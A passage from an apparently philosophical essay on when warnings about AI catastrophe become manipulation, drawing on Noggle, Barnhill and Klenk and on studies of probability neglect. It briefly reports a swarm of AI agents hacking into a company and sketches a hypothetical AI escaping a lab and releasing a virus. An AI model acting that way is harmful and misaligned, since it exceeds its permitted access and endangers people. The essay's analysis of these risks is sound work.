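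Later work gives some support to this argument. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that expert surveys have well-documented biases and that rewording a question can substantially change the answers. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), a critical forum post, reports an extreme case, a 2023 survey about existential risk in which rewording changed the estimates by a factor of 750,000. If that is even roughly right, the respondents had no stable estimate to report.

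Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a related objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She says that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. The force of this objection depends on the estimate. Suppose Ann puts the chance that humanity will not survive the next ten years at 10 percent, Ben at 90 percent and Cora at 1 percent. Survival would be nine times as likely on Ann's estimate as on Ben's, so it would count heavily against his. It would do little to decide between Ann's and Cora's. The most frightening estimates are therefore the easiest to refute, at least for people who can safely wait.

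Evidence that arrives sooner would be more useful, but it is hard to find. The 22 participants in the institute's collaboration looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between the groups.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, accepts that the probabilities are unreliable, but his caution doesn't depend on them. International Business Times quotes him as saying that "nobody knows how to estimate" the chance that AI kills everyone, that 10 percent seems not unreasonable, and that people should obviously be cautious. A patient whose doctor has found a shadow on a scan, and says it is too early to give odds, has good reason to be afraid. A patient who stayed calm because there were no reliable odds would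 in effect be assuming the odds were very low, which is no more reliable than assuming they were high.

Without a restriction, this reply would justify fear of any danger whose probability is unknown, such as a hostile civilization listening to our radio signals. An unknown risk merits concern only when there are specific grounds for taking it seriously, and people can examine those grounds without agreeing on a probability. There are such grounds for AI. Companies are trying to build systems more capable than people, and the Los Angeles Times reports that a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked into another company in the summer of 2026. There are also grounds for less concern. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that making a deadly virus involves so many delicate steps that an attempt would more likely fail than succeed.

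The unreliability of the estimates is also a stronger argument against policy than against fear. A law that imposes heavy burdens needs a justification that people who reject the advocate's estimate can accept. Some measures have such a justification. In the AI Impacts survey, 72 percent of researchers wanted more AI safety research, although they were almost evenly split on whether progress should be faster or slower. An individual does not need to justify her fear to anyone else, and she cannot put off having some level of fear until the estimates improve.

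The evidence more plausibly supports a range, perhaps from a fraction of a percent to about 20 percent, than exactly 10 percent. Ann's estimate is then one of many reasonable ones. Cora's private estimate of 1 percent is also reasonable, but the fear she evokes is still far too strong. Some researchers gave estimates as high as Ben's, but that does not show that the evidence supports his.

### What an advocate with an unusual estimate owes the audience

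The AI Impacts results limit how many researchers could agree with Ben. A total of 1,489 people answered across three versions of the question. Of these, 51 percent gave a probability of at least 10 percent, 26 percent gave at least 25 percent, and the mean was 18.2 percent. At most about 14 percent can have given 90 percent or more, because a larger group would have raised the mean above 18.2 percent. The true share is probably much smaller.

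Ben may not realize how unusual he is. Half of an audience like the one at Harvard might find 90 percent a little high but not strange.

He does not owe his audience a lower number. If he said 10 percent, he would be doing what Dev does, and his audience would not learn how one informed person reads the evidence. But he should tell them that most informed people disagree with him, because listeners who can't check his reasoning will probably assume that he speaks for his field. He can say in one sentence that he puts the probability at 90 percent and that the median researcher in the largest surveys puts it at 10 percent or less.

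He should say this where the audience will notice it. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, has published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade acknowledges the sample is not representative. It found people through its own contacts, and safety teams are overrepresented. But the acknowledgment is in a list of frequently asked questions, which someone who sees only a clip of Irving will not read.

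An audience that knows only that Ben is in a small minority should discount his warning. An advocate might object that telling them this weakens a warning that could be true, since some people who were right about earlier dangers were also in a small minority. Ben can respond by giving his reasons. If he has seen evidence that other researchers have not, such as unpublished test results, 90 percent may be warranted, and he should share as much of that evidence as he is free to disclose.

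People who reassure have the same duty. Someone who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at one in a million is giving an estimate far below even the median superforecaster's, and should say so before telling an audience to relax.

Ben should also explain what his 90 percent refers to. Extinction by 2035 and a permanent loss of human control at some point are very different things to fear, and a listener cannot judge how strongly to react without knowing which he means.

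## When does frightening people become manipulation?

An advocate who thinks a danger is small but tries to terrify people about it seems to wrong them, even if the danger turns out to be large. People usually call this manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, but the advocate's honest estimate of the danger is central to one influential account.

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) starts from eight examples, including a swindler who poses as a police officer, an advertiser who hints that a car will make its buyer sexy, and an adult who sulks to get his way. Sulking need not deceive anyone, so manipulation can't simply be deception. Noggle argues that these people all try to lead someone astray. He compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers inside a person, each with an ideal setting. On his account, a person acts manipulatively by trying to move someone's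 levers further from their ideal settings.

### Ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions

A belief should be true, so lying is a form of manipulation. People should also attend to a belief if and only if it is true and relevant to their situation. In *Othello*, Iago violates this ideal by drawing attention to red herrings, such as a misplaced handkerchief. Fundraisers violate it when they don't mention that most of the donations pay for salaries and other overhead.

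A person should most want to do what she believes she has most reason to do. Someone who offers bread to a man who has decided to fast tries to make him want the bread more than he wants to fast, even though he thinks he has more reason to fast.

One of Noggle's two ideals for emotions is that they should be appropriate, which is close to what other philosophers mean by fitting. Jealousy is inappropriate if the lover is faithful. An emotion can also be of the wrong kind. For example, when Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul, some sadness is appropriate, but Paul tries to make Peter angry because he wants Peter to dislike Mary.

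The other ideal concerns salience, or how strongly something stands out and holds attention. Noggle takes the idea from Ronald de Sousa's book *The Rationality of Emotion*, which describes emotions as patterns of attention that influence which questions we ask and which inferences we draw. Fear, for example, makes people notice a tornado coming toward them. Ideally, emotions draw attention to whatever matters most in the situation.

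An emotion can be appropriate and still violate this ideal. Jill is anxious because her employer may soon lay people off. While she and Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, he reminds her of the layoffs so that she will be too anxious to resist his choice. Her anxiety may fit the threat to her job, but that threat has nothing to do with the holidays.

### Why the honest estimate matters

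Reasonable people disagree about which emotions are appropriate, so Noggle has to say whose ideals count. He considers objective ideals, the ideals of the person being influenced, and the ideals that the influencer accepts for that person. He chooses the influencer's ideals because this makes manipulation parallel to lying. If you tell someone what you believe to be false, you lie, even if it turns out to be true. Using the influencer's ideals also means that people can tell whether they are acting manipulatively, and there would be little point in prohibiting manipulation if they couldn't.

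On this account, an advocate manipulates her audience's fear if she tries to make them more afraid than she thinks they should be. How afraid she thinks they should be depends mostly on her honest estimate of the danger, but also on her view of how much fear a given danger merits. She might believe that the chance of extinction is 1 percent and that even this merits terror, as it would if fear should be proportional to expected loss. If she gives the 1 percent figure and tries to terrify people, she may be wrong about how much fear the danger merits, but she isn't trying to make them more afraid than she thinks they should be.

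Of the four advocates imagined earlier, Ann believes the 10 percent estimate that their shared evidence supports, and she evokes fear to match, so she does not manipulate anyone. Ben doesn't either, because he sincerely believes his estimate of 90 percent. Noggle says that an eccentric who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat does not lie, and Ben's case is similar.

Cora, who believes the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent but evokes the fear that a 90 percent chance would merit, manipulates her audience, even if the real danger happens to be near 90 percent. She might say that her listeners are complacent, and that she only means to shock them into paying attention before she gives them her actual estimate. Noggle counts leading someone into a bad state on the way to a better one as manipulation, but thinks it may sometimes be permissible, depending on how valuable the final state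 is and how bad the intermediate one is. Cora's excuse is weak if she expects many of her listeners to leave before the correction.

Dev, who puts the probability of catastrophe at 90 percent but evokes only the fear that 10 percent would warrant, is harder to classify because whether he manipulates people depends on his audience. If they have never thought about AI, he raises their fear toward the level he thinks right, though not all the way. If they already put the probability at around 50 percent, as the audience at the Harvard event did on average, he manipulates them by calming them, because this moves their fear further from the level he thinks right.

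Dev may also manipulate the first audience's beliefs. If he hides his own estimate to make them think the danger is smaller than he believes it is, he is like the fundraisers who keep quiet about overhead.

### Manipulating people with the right amount of fear

Ann could still manipulate people without making them more afraid than she thinks they should be, for example by attaching their fear to the wrong object. Suppose she worries that future AI systems will pursue aims nobody intended, but finds that this bores people. She instead shows them a video of a factory robot hitting a worker, knowing that a faulty sensor caused the accident. The audience ends up as frightened of AI as she thinks a 10 percent chance of catastrophe merits, but they are thinking about an accident she considers irrelevant.

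*Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) discusses a television advertisement for Lyndon Johnson's 1964 presidential campaign. It showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, and a voice insinuated that Johnson's opponent, Barry Goldwater, was likely to start a nuclear war. Fear of nuclear war was surely fitting in 1964. The objection is that the advertisement attached this fear to Goldwater. On Noggle's 1996 account, the people who made it acted manipulatively if they didn't believe he was that dangerous.

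According to Noggle, the political theorist Keith Dowding thinks that an emotional appeal is not manipulative if the persuader really has the emotion and if the same thing arouses it in both persuader and audience. A politician who fears immigration because immigrants might vote for the other party would break the second condition by making voters fear crime. Ann breaks it too, because the video doesn't frighten her.

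Dowding offers these as conditions that guarantee an appeal is not manipulative, so an appeal can fail them without being manipulative. For example, an advocate who has worried about AI for ten years may no longer feel much fear. If she still thinks fear fits the danger, it would be odd to call her manipulative for evoking it in others.

The other way is to use a fitting fear to hide a relevant fact. Suppose legislators ask the head of an AI company why it leaked its customers' private messages. He replies with a vivid description of human extinction and gives his honest estimate of its probability. The legislators' fear may be as strong as he thinks it should be. But if he brought up extinction to keep them from returning to the leak, he has manipulated them, as Jack manipulated Jill.

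Bělohrad (2019), in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, defends Noggle's account against criticism but argues that manipulation essentially involves deception about the manipulator's intentions. On this view, the executive's fault is slightly different: he pretends to be informing the legislators when he is trying to distract them. This seems a good description of his conduct, but Bělohrad's view does not cover every case. Noggle points out that a child who nags for ice cream makes no secret of what she wants.

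People sometimes complain that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI is already causing. On Noggle's 1996 account, this distraction is manipulative only if the speaker thinks those harms matter more to the discussion. An advocate who sincerely believes that extinction is the most important thing legislators could discuss may be wrong, but she is not trying to lead them astray.

The hidden fact can also be the probability of catastrophe. An advocate might describe the end of the world so vividly that nobody asks how likely it is, and psychologists have tested whether fear has this effect. If she thinks the probability is relevant and hopes people will overlook it, she is acting manipulatively even if she states it.

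### Does every appeal to fear bypass reason?

A broader objection is that evoking fear is always manipulative because it influences people without giving them reasons. This draws on a common view that manipulation bypasses reason. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes several versions of that view.

A message that literally bypassed reason would be something like a subliminal message that makes people buy a drink without thinking about it. Hardly any everyday manipulation works this way, and neither do warnings about AI, since people who hear one usually argue about it.

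Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. But people can usually tell when someone is nagging them or making them feel guilty, and we still call both manipulation. An advocate who tells her audience that she is frightened and that they should be too is not hiding her influence either.

If manipulation is instead any influence other than rational argument, then even Ann manipulates people. To avoid it, she would have to state her 10 percent, give her evidence and leave out anything frightening. This definition is too broad. Graphic pictures of the effects of smoking are not obviously manipulative, even when they tell smokers nothing new. Many of Churchill's wartime speeches stirred emotions, but Noggle finds it implausible to call them manipulative for that reason.

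The objection also assumes that emotion plays no part in understanding. Suppose a woman reads that there is a 10 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, accepts the figure, and gives it no more thought than the number of moons orbiting Jupiter. If the figure is right, her belief is true, but she hasn't asked whether her children are in danger, what researchers are doing about it, or why anyone is building such systems. If she then hears Ann speak and becomes afraid, she may ask these questions. She would then have a better grasp of what the probability means, even though it hasn't changed.

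On de Sousa's view, part of what emotions do is prompt questions. Fitting fear can therefore be a way of grasping a danger, and evoking it can help someone reason. Noggle makes a similar point about sadness. If you describe starving children vividly so that I feel sad enough to take their suffering as seriously as you think I should, you have not manipulated me.

The people advocates are speaking to often need some feeling to take in what a number means, even if a sufficiently rational person, like D'Arms's emotionless alien, might grasp the danger without any fear.

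This reply does not show that any particular fear is a good guide. Cora's listeners also feel that they have understood something, but they are worse informed than before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if we count appeals to emotion as rational, we still have to say which ones are manipulative. On Noggle's account, an appeal is manipulative when the person making it tries to produce an emotion that she thinks is inappropriate or that directs attention to the wrong thing.

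Some appeals to fear get in the way of thinking. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, recounts Jason Hanna's example of someone who uses a certain tone of voice because it will stop the listener from thinking for herself. An advocate could do the same by frightening a crowd and insisting that everyone sign a petition before leaving the room. Her fault is that she tries to prevent people from thinking, which she would not be doing if she gave an equally frightening speech and then took questions for an hour.

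### Pressure

Other philosophers describe manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that taking it is best, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor.

A warning about AI is not pressure in this sense, however frightening it is, because the advocate does not impose the catastrophe on people who disagree with her. But she can add pressure to the warning. Suppose Ben tells a colleague that nobody who loves her children would refuse to sign his petition. The colleague thinks the petition is useless but signs it to avoid his contempt. Ben sincerely believes in the danger, and he may also believe what he says about parents. If he does, he seems not to have manipulated her on Noggle's 1996 account, because he thinks her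 guilt is appropriate, but on the pressure view he has.

In *Manipulation*, Noggle (2025) tries to unify two kinds of manipulation, trickery and pressure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. In trickery the mistake is a faulty belief, desire or emotion, and in pressure it is akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgment.

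This explains Ben's petition if his colleague thinks she ought to refuse and gives in anyway, but not if she reasonably decides that signing is worth it to keep the peace at work. The patient may have reasoned the same way about the doctor. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen also doubts that manipulative pressure works by akrasia. It may be simpler to accept that an advocate can treat people badly by frightening them about AI or by threatening them with her disapproval, and that these are different wrongs.

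### Barnhill's revisions

In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's 1996 account of manipulation and revises it step by step. Her test for emotions is whether the influencer causes what he takes to be an inappropriate kind or degree of emotion. In one example, Mike doesn't want his daughter Janice to spend her savings on a trip to Brazil. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. In another, Janice has embezzled money from her employer, and Mike makes her feel guilty until she returns it. Mike thinks the guilt is excessive in the first case but not in the second, so only the first is manipulation. By this test, an advocate manipulates people if she evokes more fear than she thinks is right, or fear where she thinks another emotion belongs.

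Barnhill's first revision is that manipulation has to succeed. If Cora's listeners are unmoved, she has only tried to manipulate them. Barnhill also excludes lying. If Cora says that the probability is 90 percent, she lies, but if she gives no number and relies on sinister music and images of empty cities, she manipulates. Noggle would call both manipulation. They disagree mostly about classification, since Cora behaves badly either way, but the classification affects how a critic should put the charge, because an advocate who gave an honest number may still have manipulated her audience.

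Barnhill's last revision concerns self-interest. In a fictional example, an adviser persuades President George W. Bush to invade Iraq by telling him that it will help him win re-election. The adviser thinks this is a terribly selfish reason to invade a country, so he makes Bush fall short of the adviser's own ideals. But Barnhill thinks he is advising Bush, not manipulating him. She therefore adds that influence is manipulation only if it makes people fall short in a way that is typically against their own interest, or likely to be against it in the situation.

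Excessive fear easily meets this condition, since it makes Cora's listeners lose sleep and peace of mind and may lead them to bad decisions. Too little fear probably meets it too, because people who underestimate dangers typically fail to protect themselves. A listener who can do nothing about AI may be happier if Dev calms her down, but Barnhill's definition requires only that the shortfall be of a kind that typically harms people.

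### Advocates who don't care

Noggle's 1996 account has trouble with a fifth advocate, Eli, who has never asked himself how likely an AI catastrophe is or how frightened people should be. He makes three videos, shows each to a test audience, and releases the one that gets the most signatures on his petition. He has no ideal for his audience's fear, so he can't be trying to make them fall short of it. Yet he seems at least as manipulative as Cora.

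In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulators choose their methods because they work, and are negligent about whether those methods reveal reasons to the people they influence. He compares this to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which differs from lying in that the speaker doesn't care whether what he says is true. Klenk's account applies to Eli, who doesn't care whether the fear he causes is fitting.

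Klenk does not require people to give up emotional appeals. He says a method reveals reasons if it helps people recognize their reasons and, because of that, act, think or feel as those reasons support. He allows that a picture or a display of emotion can do this. Ann can show frightening images if she chooses them because they help people understand the danger.

The account also applies when the audience's fear is warranted. Klenk imagines a politician who doesn't care about the environment but gives good arguments for protecting it because voters care, and he counts this as manipulation. A politician could do the same with AI, presenting the best evidence for the danger only because fear of AI is popular. The verdict is less obvious here than in Eli's case, since the voters have good reasons for their fear and the politician has told them nothing false.

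Klenk himself says that a marketer can put up a poster about the real benefits of a medicine without caring about the people who read it. On his account, the marketer and the politician differ in whether they would have used another method if this one had not revealed reasons. The politician would have used bad arguments just as readily. That is a serious defect in his character, but it seems better to say that he was ready to manipulate the voters than that he manipulated them.

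### Is Ben a manipulator?

The accounts disagree most about Ben. The table compares three answers to the question of whether each advocate manipulates people's fear.

| Advocate | By the advocate's own ideals | By what the evidence supports | By whether the advocate cares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | No | No | No, if she wants people to see the reasons |
| Ben | No | Yes | No, if he wants people to see the reasons |
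| Cora | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dev | Depends on how afraid the audience already is | No | Yes, if he only wants to sound sensible |
| Eli | No | Depends on how frightening the video is | Yes |

Hanna argues for objective ideals, which is the second answer if the evidence is the objective standard. This answer is appealing because Ben's listeners are as badly misled as Cora's. Werner adds that Noggle's 1996 account seems to work backwards, because the more self-serving or careless an influencer's view of what is good for others, the less likely he is to violate his own ideals and so to count as a manipulator.

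Ben might have studied the evidence for years and made an honest mistake, or he might earn his living from alarming lectures and never have asked why most of his colleagues disagree with him. Both versions of Ben are sincere, so by their own ideals neither manipulates anyone, although the second seems much closer to it. Klenk's account does not clearly separate them either, because the second Ben was careless in forming his estimate but may still want people to see the reasons as he sees them. Werner suggests that influencers may have some responsibility to overcome this kind of bias, and that failing to try may be part of what makes a person manipulative.

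Objective ideals also have strange consequences. Suppose Ben strengthens the fear of a friend who, after thinking hard, also puts the probability at 90 percent. By an objective standard he has manipulated her, although both of them believe her fear is now closer to what it should be. If the standard were the real danger, nobody could yet say whether Ben is a manipulator. Bělohrad doubts that there is always an objectively appropriate emotion, because two people may know the same facts and value them differently. This is a smaller problem for extinction, which nearly everyone thinks is terrible, but people may still differ over how much fear it merits.

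Noggle later suggested using both standards. According to Werner, he proposed in 2018 that we use a person's own ideals to judge whether they are guilty of acting manipulatively, and objective ideals for questions of public policy. A television station deciding whether to broadcast Ben's lecture could then judge it by the evidence, without deciding whether Ben is a manipulator. Werner complains that this splits the concept of manipulation in two, but that does little harm here because the station and Ben's friends are asking different questions.

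The first Ben seems to mislead people without manipulating them. He is still open to criticism, and the second Ben even more so. Noggle describes a sincere racist who tries to make other people afraid of another race. Noggle does not count this as manipulation, since the racist thinks the fear is appropriate, but says it may be worse than the same conduct by someone who only pretends to be racist. Calling Ben reckless, or just wrong, may be more accurate and more damaging than calling him manipulative.

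Ben can also become a manipulator by his own standards if he hides a relevant fact. He does this if he knows that most informed people disagree with him, thinks his listeners would want to know, and leaves it out because it would weaken the effect of his warning.

A less obvious problem is that Ben's listeners haven't studied the evidence as he has. Werner argues that Noggle's 1996 account does not say how far an influencer must put himself in other people's place when deciding what is ideal for them. Ben thinks 90 percent is the right estimate for someone who knows the evidence as well as he does. He may also think that someone who has heard only that a few experts say 90 percent, and that most say 10 percent or less, should be much less afraid. If so, it isn't clear which level of fear is his ideal for his audience. He can largely avoid the problem by explaining his reasons, because his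 listeners can then judge the evidence for themselves.

### What an accuser has to know

It is hard to establish that a real advocate is being manipulative, because that depends on what she believes and expects. In Noggle's example, Smith makes Jones very angry. To decide whether Smith acted manipulatively, we need to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and how Smith expects to affect that anger. A critic of an AI warning would need to know the same things about the advocate's view of her audience's fear. Noggle concludes that we should mostly encourage people to examine their own intentions, and be slow to blame others for manipulation.

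Manipulation is even harder to judge when a group produces the warning. A short film about AI may have a scriptwriter, an editor, a scientific adviser and a funder who all estimate the danger differently, and the adviser may believe every word of a film that the editor thinks is absurdly alarming. Noggle suggests that the attitudes that count in such cases could be those of the majority, the person who makes the final decision or the person who delivers the message, but does not choose among them.

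Still, some evidence bears directly on the charge of manipulation. Private messages may show that an advocate thinks the risk is far lower than they say in public. Records of how a group tested its videos may show that nobody asked whether the most effective one was accurate. An advocate's profit from alarm is much weaker evidence, because people who profit from a belief often hold it sincerely. Jacob Coxon's accusation against AI executives also concerns a gap between public and private statements, but if he is right, the executives are making the public less afraid than they think it should be.

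## Does fear make people ignore how likely the danger is?

An advocate can give an honest probability and still frighten people so much that they pay little attention to it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this reaction probability neglect. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argues that people who feel strongly about an outcome tend to think about how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. They don't ignore probability altogether, in his view, but large differences in it affect them much less than they should. If warnings about AI have this effect, people may be about as afraid of a 1 percent chance of catastrophe as of a 50 percent chance.

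### Electric shocks and arsenic

Sunstein's clearest evidence comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001). Some people imagined a study that might give them a short, painful but not dangerous electric shock, and others imagined one that might cost them $20. Each person saw one probability of the shock or loss and said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. The table shows the median payments.

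| Bad outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 | 18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | 1.4 |

People would pay almost as much to avoid a shock they would probably never get as to avoid one they were nearly certain to get. Sunstein thinks voters treat frightening risks the same way, and so demand regulation of very unlikely dangers.

The result has a simpler explanation, though. A 99 percent chance of losing $20 is an expected loss of $19.80, which people can calculate without feeling anything. A shock has no standard price, so people who saw only the 1 percent version had to make one up. They may have ignored the probability because they didn't know how to use it, rather than because they were afraid.

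Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, describe a test that avoids this problem by comparing cancer with cancer. They asked law students how much they would pay to remove arsenic from drinking water. The arsenic caused cancer in either one person in 100,000 or one in a million, and half the students also read that the cancer was gruesome and ate away at the internal organs. At Harvard, students who read the plain description would pay an average of $241 to remove the larger risk and $59 to remove the smaller one. Those who read the gruesome description would pay $250 and $211. This suggests the vivid details made the tenfold difference in risk matter less. But one group had only 13 students, and the options jumped from $400 to "$800 or more", so a few people could have changed an average a great deal.

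Even the students who read the plain description would pay only four times as much to eliminate a risk ten times as large. Sunstein acknowledges that people are bad at telling small probabilities apart whether or not they are emotional. In one study he cites, people were willing to pay the same insurance premium, on average, against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million. So a listener who reacts the same way to a one-in-a-thousand and a one-in-a-million chance of AI catastrophe may be calm and simply have trouble telling such small probabilities apart.

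Anger, like fear, may make people less sensitive to how likely a danger is. Sunstein and Zeckhauser report an experiment in which a tenfold difference in risk affected people's reactions to radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into basements from the ground, but not to nuclear waste, which other people had created. Advocates often say that AI companies are gambling with everyone's lives, and this may make listeners less sensitive to the odds even if it doesn't frighten them.

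### Do the results replicate?

Rottenstreich and Hsee also tested a pleasant outcome. Forty people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favorite movie star. When they were certain to get what they chose, 35 percent preferred the kiss. When they had only a 1 percent chance of getting it, 70 percent did. This seemed to show that people give a small probability more weight when the outcome stirs their emotions.

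Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated this experiment with 7,218 people. This time 51 percent preferred the kiss when it was certain and 47 percent when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only attempt to replicate the paper and classes it as a failure. The failed replication doesn't refute the shock result, because fear may work differently from desire, but the kiss and shock experiments tested the same idea.

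Berns, Capra and colleagues (2007), in *A shocking experiment*, gave 37 people real shocks. The participants lay in a brain scanner with electrodes on one foot and went through 120 trials that showed them what the different shocks felt like. They then chose 60 times between two gambles, such as a one-in-six chance of a strong shock and a one-in-three chance of a weaker one. To estimate how much weight people gave to a probability p, the researchers used a standard formula:

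w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, people take probabilities at face value. If γ is lower, they give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. The median estimate of γ was 0.685, almost the same as the 0.69 and 0.70 that earlier studies found for imaginary losses of money. With this value, a one-in-six chance of a shock counts as about 23 percent and a five-in-six chance as about 70 percent. The likelier shock therefore gets about three times the weight of the less likely one, when it should get five times. People distorted the probabilities, but they were clearly paying attention to them.

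These participants had advantages that a frightened listener lacks. They had already felt dozens of shocks, they saw each probability as a slice of a pie chart, and they could compare two gambles side by side. The experiment also didn't include probabilities as low as 1 percent.

It seems safe to say that people often respond too little to differences between small probabilities. It is plausible that fear makes this much worse, and other studies have found that people choose differently when the outcomes are medical treatments than when they are sums of money. But the evidence for this effect of fear is weaker than the famous $7 and $10 figures suggest.

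Being equally afraid of two different probabilities is not always a mistake, either. It is hard to defend for a brief shock, but on the expected-loss scale, a 1 percent and a 50 percent chance of extinction merit practically the same fear. Sunstein also makes an exception for dangers that nobody can assign a probability to, and thinks that focusing on the worst case may be sensible for them. People who agree with Hinton that nobody knows how to estimate the chance that AI kills everyone could use this exception to defend their focus on the worst case.

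### Why a detailed story can seem likelier

Sunstein and Zeckhauser mention a study in which people offered more for flight insurance covering only terrorism than for insurance covering every cause, including terrorism. They think the word "terrorism" brings vivid images to mind, while "all causes" does not.

How much people will pay for insurance is not the same as how likely they think a crash is. But people can make the same mistake about likelihood, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. A specific story can never be more probable than the broader event that contains it, because whenever the story comes true, so does the event. Consider these two predictions:

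- AI will kill most people by 2040.
- An AI system will copy itself out of a laboratory, earn money online, pay somebody to make a virus and release it, killing most people by 2040.

The second prediction must be less likely than the first, because AI could also kill most people in other ways. But it may well seem more likely, because it explains how the catastrophe would happen.

Suppose each of the four steps in the story has a 70 percent chance of happening if the earlier steps have happened. The chance that all four happen is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent. If a writer makes the story more gripping by adding four more steps that are just as likely, the chance falls to about 6 percent. A listener may not notice how unlikely the whole story is, because each step sounds likely.

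Critics can make the opposite mistake. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, examines two well-known warnings from 2025, the scenario *AI 2027* and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He says that both rest on a chain of claims: AI will rapidly improve itself, become far more capable than people, and have aims lethally different from ours. Testing each link in turn, as he does, is a good way to examine a particular argument. But a weak link makes AI catastrophe unlikely only if every route to catastrophe depends on it. People could use AI to build weapons, for example, even if AI never rapidly improves itself. Twenty stories of catastrophe that each have a 1 percent chance of coming true, and that can't come true together, add up to a 20 percent chance of catastrophe.

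A detailed story can also improve someone's judgment. If she thinks AI catastrophe is impossible because she can't imagine how software could kill anybody, one believable story is a good reason to accept that it's possible, but she still has to ask how likely it is.

### Three reactions to a warning about AI

Critics of AI warnings often fail to distinguish three effects a warning could have. Suppose Ann tells an audience that there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and vividly describes what it would be like.

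- Fay is terrified, and would be just as terrified if Ann had said 0.1 percent. She neglects the probability.
- Gus goes home believing that the chance is 60 percent. He overestimates the probability.
- Hana remembers the 10 percent and is about as worried as it merits, but she no longer cares that employers use biased software to reject job applicants. She neglects other harms.

Gus's mistake is different from Fay's. He may care a great deal about how likely the catastrophe is, and be frightened because he has the probability wrong.

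### Do extinction stories distract people from other harms?

People often complain that warnings make others react like Hana. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people discuss extreme risks in public, quotes a *Nature* editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial called stories about existential risk "fearmongering".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this complaint in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely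 various outcomes were within ten years, or how great their impact would be. The table shows how much the existential risk headlines changed people's ratings relative to the control group.

| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
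| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. If anything, they also made people more inclined to think AI capable of immediate harm, rather than distracting them from it. In Study 3, every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

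The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harm in Study 2, which only just missed significance after the correction. The drop did not appear again in Study 3, which was larger, so it was probably chance. But people in Study 3 rated every kind of outcome, whereas those in Study 2 rated one statement of each kind, and answering more questions about immediate harm might remind people that they care about it.

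A few headlines are also much less exposure than years of news coverage. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce attention to present problems, which is a fair summary.

The complaint may also be that talk of extinction distracts governments and funders rather than ordinary citizens. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave this question open. A politician might care as much as ever about biased software and still spend the year's only committee hearing on extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support for this version of the complaint either, citing evidence that attention to immediate harms has not fallen as talk of existential risk has grown, and in some cases has risen. This is somewhat reassuring, but attention to immediate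 harms might have risen even more without the talk of extinction.

### Do warnings make people overestimate the danger?

Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about existential risk can raise people's assessment of it, though only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They came to suspect that the question they used to measure this mixed how likely a harm was with how great its impact would be.

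A larger change followed the public event at Harvard in March 2026, where Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk about his book and then answered questions from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares and Kestin wrote, reports that the audience's median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment was already 50 percent before the event and rose to 70 percent afterward.

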